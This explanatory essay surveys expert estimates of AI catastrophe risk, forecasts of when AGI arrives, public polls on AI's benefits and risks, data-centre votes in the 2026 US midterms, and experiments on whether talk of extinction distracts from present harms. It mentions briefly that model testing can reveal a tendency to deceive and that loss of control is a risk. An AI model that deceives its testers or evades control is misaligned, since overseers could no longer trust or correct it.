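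Experts expected precautions to help least with some of the harms that matter most for destabilisation. One expert wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes concentrated power hard to reverse by technical means. Testing a new model can reveal a tendency to deceive, but it does not change who owns the model. However, Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

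Adding these percentages together would be a mistake. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the same event could count under several headings, and the study did not ask about the combined risk.

### How far the specialists disagree

The experts' estimates vary widely around the averages. For concentration of power, the 95% confidence interval around the average runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, and 80 experts claimed knowledge of the subject. If all 80 answered, an interval that wide implies that their estimates had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. A panel in which one expert in five said 75% and the others said 4% would have almost the same average and spread, so perhaps hardly any of the experts believe that the chance is about 18%.

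Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. The experts also disagreed more about risks with no past cases to learn from, such as concentrated power and loss of control. They agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. They considered users and the general public most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

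People who choose to study AI risk probably worry about it more than other experts do. Some of the panel nominated themselves, and only 20% of the people whose invitations the researchers could track took part. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these are for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people rather than one million. The two sets of estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to, though specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

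### How soon powerful AI might arrive

An expert who thinks AI will outperform people by 2030 has reason to rate the risks of the next few years higher than one who expects this in 2040. Forecasts made in November 2026 differ by at least ten years.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg's "Minimal AGI" is an artificial general intelligence that can do the kinds of mental task people typically can.

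In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel published, he gives a median date of 2040. But he also sees about a 20% chance that AI will improve so explosively that it surpasses every human expert before 2029.

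Part of the gap between these forecasts comes from definitions. A system could handle most ordinary mental tasks in 2027 without automating every job until 2040, in which case Legg and Erdil would both be right. The rest depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own development. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) cites a METR report which estimated that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely for this reason. That supports the shorter forecasts, though it covers only one company and one year.

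The case for continuing to release useful AI models is stronger if the danger is further away. Suppose a government banned new models at the start of 2027 to prevent a danger that would arrive in 2030. Its citizens would go without better tutors and medical advice for three years before the ban prevented anything. If the danger would not arrive until 2040, they would go without for 13 years, and the government could have waited for better evidence.

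It does not strengthen the case for putting off preparations. If work on the eight-year unemployment insurance scheme imagined earlier began in 2027, the scheme would be ready in 2035, five years too late on Patel's forecast and five years early on Erdil's median. Being early would cost some money, but being late could leave millions of people without support. Erdil also gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, which is high enough to justify preparing for one. Forged recordings or a crash in AI investment could do serious damage before any of these dates.

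### Whether people think the benefits outweigh the risks

Pollsters have asked the public whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and the answers depend a good deal on the wording. In Australia, 64% of people thought in 2026 that the risks to society outweighed the benefits, up from 52% in 2024, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). American results were more varied. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll in which most registered voters thought the risks were greater, but Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports an almost even split. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts* (2026) reports a poll that asked people to choose between two statements, while Gallup (2026) offered a middle answer.

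| Poll | Wording or choice | Benefits ahead | Risks, costs or harm ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy, Australia | "The potential benefits of AI outweigh the potential risks to society", or the reverse | 34% | 64% |
| NBC News, American voters | Whether the benefits outweigh the costs, or the reverse | 34% | 57% |
| Verasight, Americans | "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks" (agree, disagree or neither) | 35% | 37% |
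| Research!America, Americans | AI has tremendous potential to improve life, or it presents significant risks such as job loss | 43% | 49% |
| Gallup, Americans | More good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts | At most 9% | 39% |

In polls taken within a single year, the share of Americans who sided with the benefits ranged from less than a tenth to more than two-fifths. Much of the difference depends on whether a poll offered a middle option. In the Gallup poll, 52% said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and many of them would presumably have picked a side if they had to. Wording also matters, because Verasight asked respondents whether they agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. A politician who quotes one of these figures as "what the public thinks" is therefore partly reporting the effects of the poll's design.

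Trends within a single poll are more reliable, because the question stays the same. In 2020, 52% of respondents to the Research!America poll chose AI's potential and 33% chose its risks, but that lead has since reversed. In Gallup's poll, the share who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, although it had been 40% in 2023.

People elsewhere are often more hopeful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026), which draws on surveys of more than 30 countries, finds that majorities in most of them see more benefits than drawbacks. Southeast Asians are the most optimistic and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI. That trust may account for some of the optimism, since people are less likely to fear a technology if they think it is competently regulated. In the West, YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative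 about AI than western Europeans* reports that 49% of Spaniards and 42% of Danes expect more benefits than drawbacks. Britons and Americans are more negative: 25% view AI favourably and 38% to 39% unfavourably.

People can be both hopeful and worried about AI. GZERO Media (2026) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration and energy security.

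### Whether using AI changes the judgement

If people who use AI think better of it than people who don't, experience may have reassured them, but people who already liked the idea were probably quicker to try it. Employees who use AI are also more likely to have had good jobs already, as the earlier figures on AI at work showed, and secure professionals have less to fear from automation.

Use and approval of AI go together in some comparisons between groups but not in others. Southeast Asia fits the pattern, since generative AI is about twice as widely used in Singapore as in the United States, but age differences do not. In an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, 68% of the youngest workers said that AI had saved them time, compared with 46% of baby boomers. Yet Research!America found that Americans aged 18 to 24 were more likely than others to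 call AI a risk, and Gallup found that opinion had worsened most among young adults.

A young programmer may save an hour a day with a chatbot and still expect it to eliminate their job. That worry is reasonable, since American payroll records show a shortage of entry-level jobs. Such a programmer has weighed a private benefit against a social risk, and being satisfied with the chatbot does not determine which one they think matters more.

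American opinion of AI has also become more negative while use has grown quickly. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity alone improves opinion, though opinion might have fallen further without it. A randomised trial could measure the effect of familiarity by giving a chatbot to half of a group of non-users and asking everyone about AI's benefits and risks before and after. Velez and colleagues gave voters a chatbot for 12 weeks, so such a trial is practical.

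### What voters did in November 2026

In the NBC exit poll after the American midterms, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). But when the polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's vote, AI came last at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The figures are compatible because a voter can consider several issues major but have only one main reason. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

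Of those 41 measures, voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them, so the industry's opponents won 40. Towns that hold such votes probably have a dispute already, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities nationally also opposed having a data centre in their own community. The effect on particular candidates is less clear. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that voters punished Republicans over data centres, but acknowledges that Democrats who featured the issue in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not.

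The objections were mostly practical, about electricity bills, water and jobs. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, said he told focus groups that data centres power services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. Voters answered that these "seem to be working pretty fine for me right now" and asked why anyone needed more. They already had these services and could not see what another data centre would add.

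Voters also want more control over AI than they think they have. In a poll published in October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation. More than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

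The election is some evidence for Jedlička's argument that a society would resist before AI could undermine it. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law requiring tests and approval of the most powerful models, though the president would still have to sign it. But resistance can fail to prevent the harm people fear. Blocking a data centre in Ohio, for example, may keep local electricity bills down without saving any clerks' jobs. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a *Newsweek* webinar he did not think there was yet a robust set of answers for how policymakers could respond to workers' fears.

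### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Several commentators who complained about the September debate thought that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The best test of this so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

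The researchers randomly assigned participants in each experiment to four main groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

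The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such stories distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after reading about extinction | Clear after correction for many tests? |
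|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | First | +0.18 (five-point scale) | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | +0.12 (five-point scale) | No |
| AI's ability to cause them | Third | +0.14 (ten-point scale) | No |
| How likely they are | Second | +0.36 (ten-point scale) | No |
| How likely they are | Third | +0.07 (ten-point scale) | No |
| How serious they would be | Second | −0.42 (ten-point scale) | Borderline |
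| How serious they would be | Third | +0.11 (ten-point scale) | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and about three of those would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Only one result suggests that the headlines distracted people from present harms, the fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought those harms would be. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was designed partly to check it. A calculation from that experiment's published figures suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. People in every group also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

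These results are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss job losses or disinformation. But the participants came from a paid online panel and read five headlines once, whereas the public has since had months of such coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, so the ratings do not show how people would divide limited time between dangers.

In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The October poll fits Hoes's more cautious claim, since Americans gave human control of AI and the protection of workers almost equal priority a month after Coxon's warning.

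Fears of human extinction could still distract politicians and editors, who have limited time for hearings and limited space on front pages. Britain's House of Lords warned that such fears must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts. Hoes and Gilardi did not study either group. Researchers could do so by counting the committee hours and articles devoted to fraud, jobs and elections before and after September 2026. If those fell as coverage of extinction rose, that would support the critics' claim about institutions, even though they seem to be wrong about readers.

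### What an opinion is evidence of

Polls are direct evidence about consent. Anyone who thinks, like Häggström, that superintelligence should be built only with most people's consent should care that more than half of American voters oppose building it, though the world's population may feel differently.

Opinion surveys are poor evidence about how large a danger is. For most of the past 30 years, majorities of Americans told Gallup that crime was rising nationally, while recorded crime mostly fell. Most people learn about crime and AI from the same news stories as everyone else, so their answers are not independent observations. Widespread optimism is likewise poor evidence that AI is safe.

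Experts know more than the public, but it may be a long time before events show which experts were right. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and nothing happens. The sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and the panel gave it 90%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. Forecasts of smaller events would give a quicker test. Researchers could ask the same experts whether the fall in hiring will spread to workers over 30 by the end of 2027, or whether a forged recording will force a country to rerun an election. They could then give more weight to the experts whose forecasts were more accurate.
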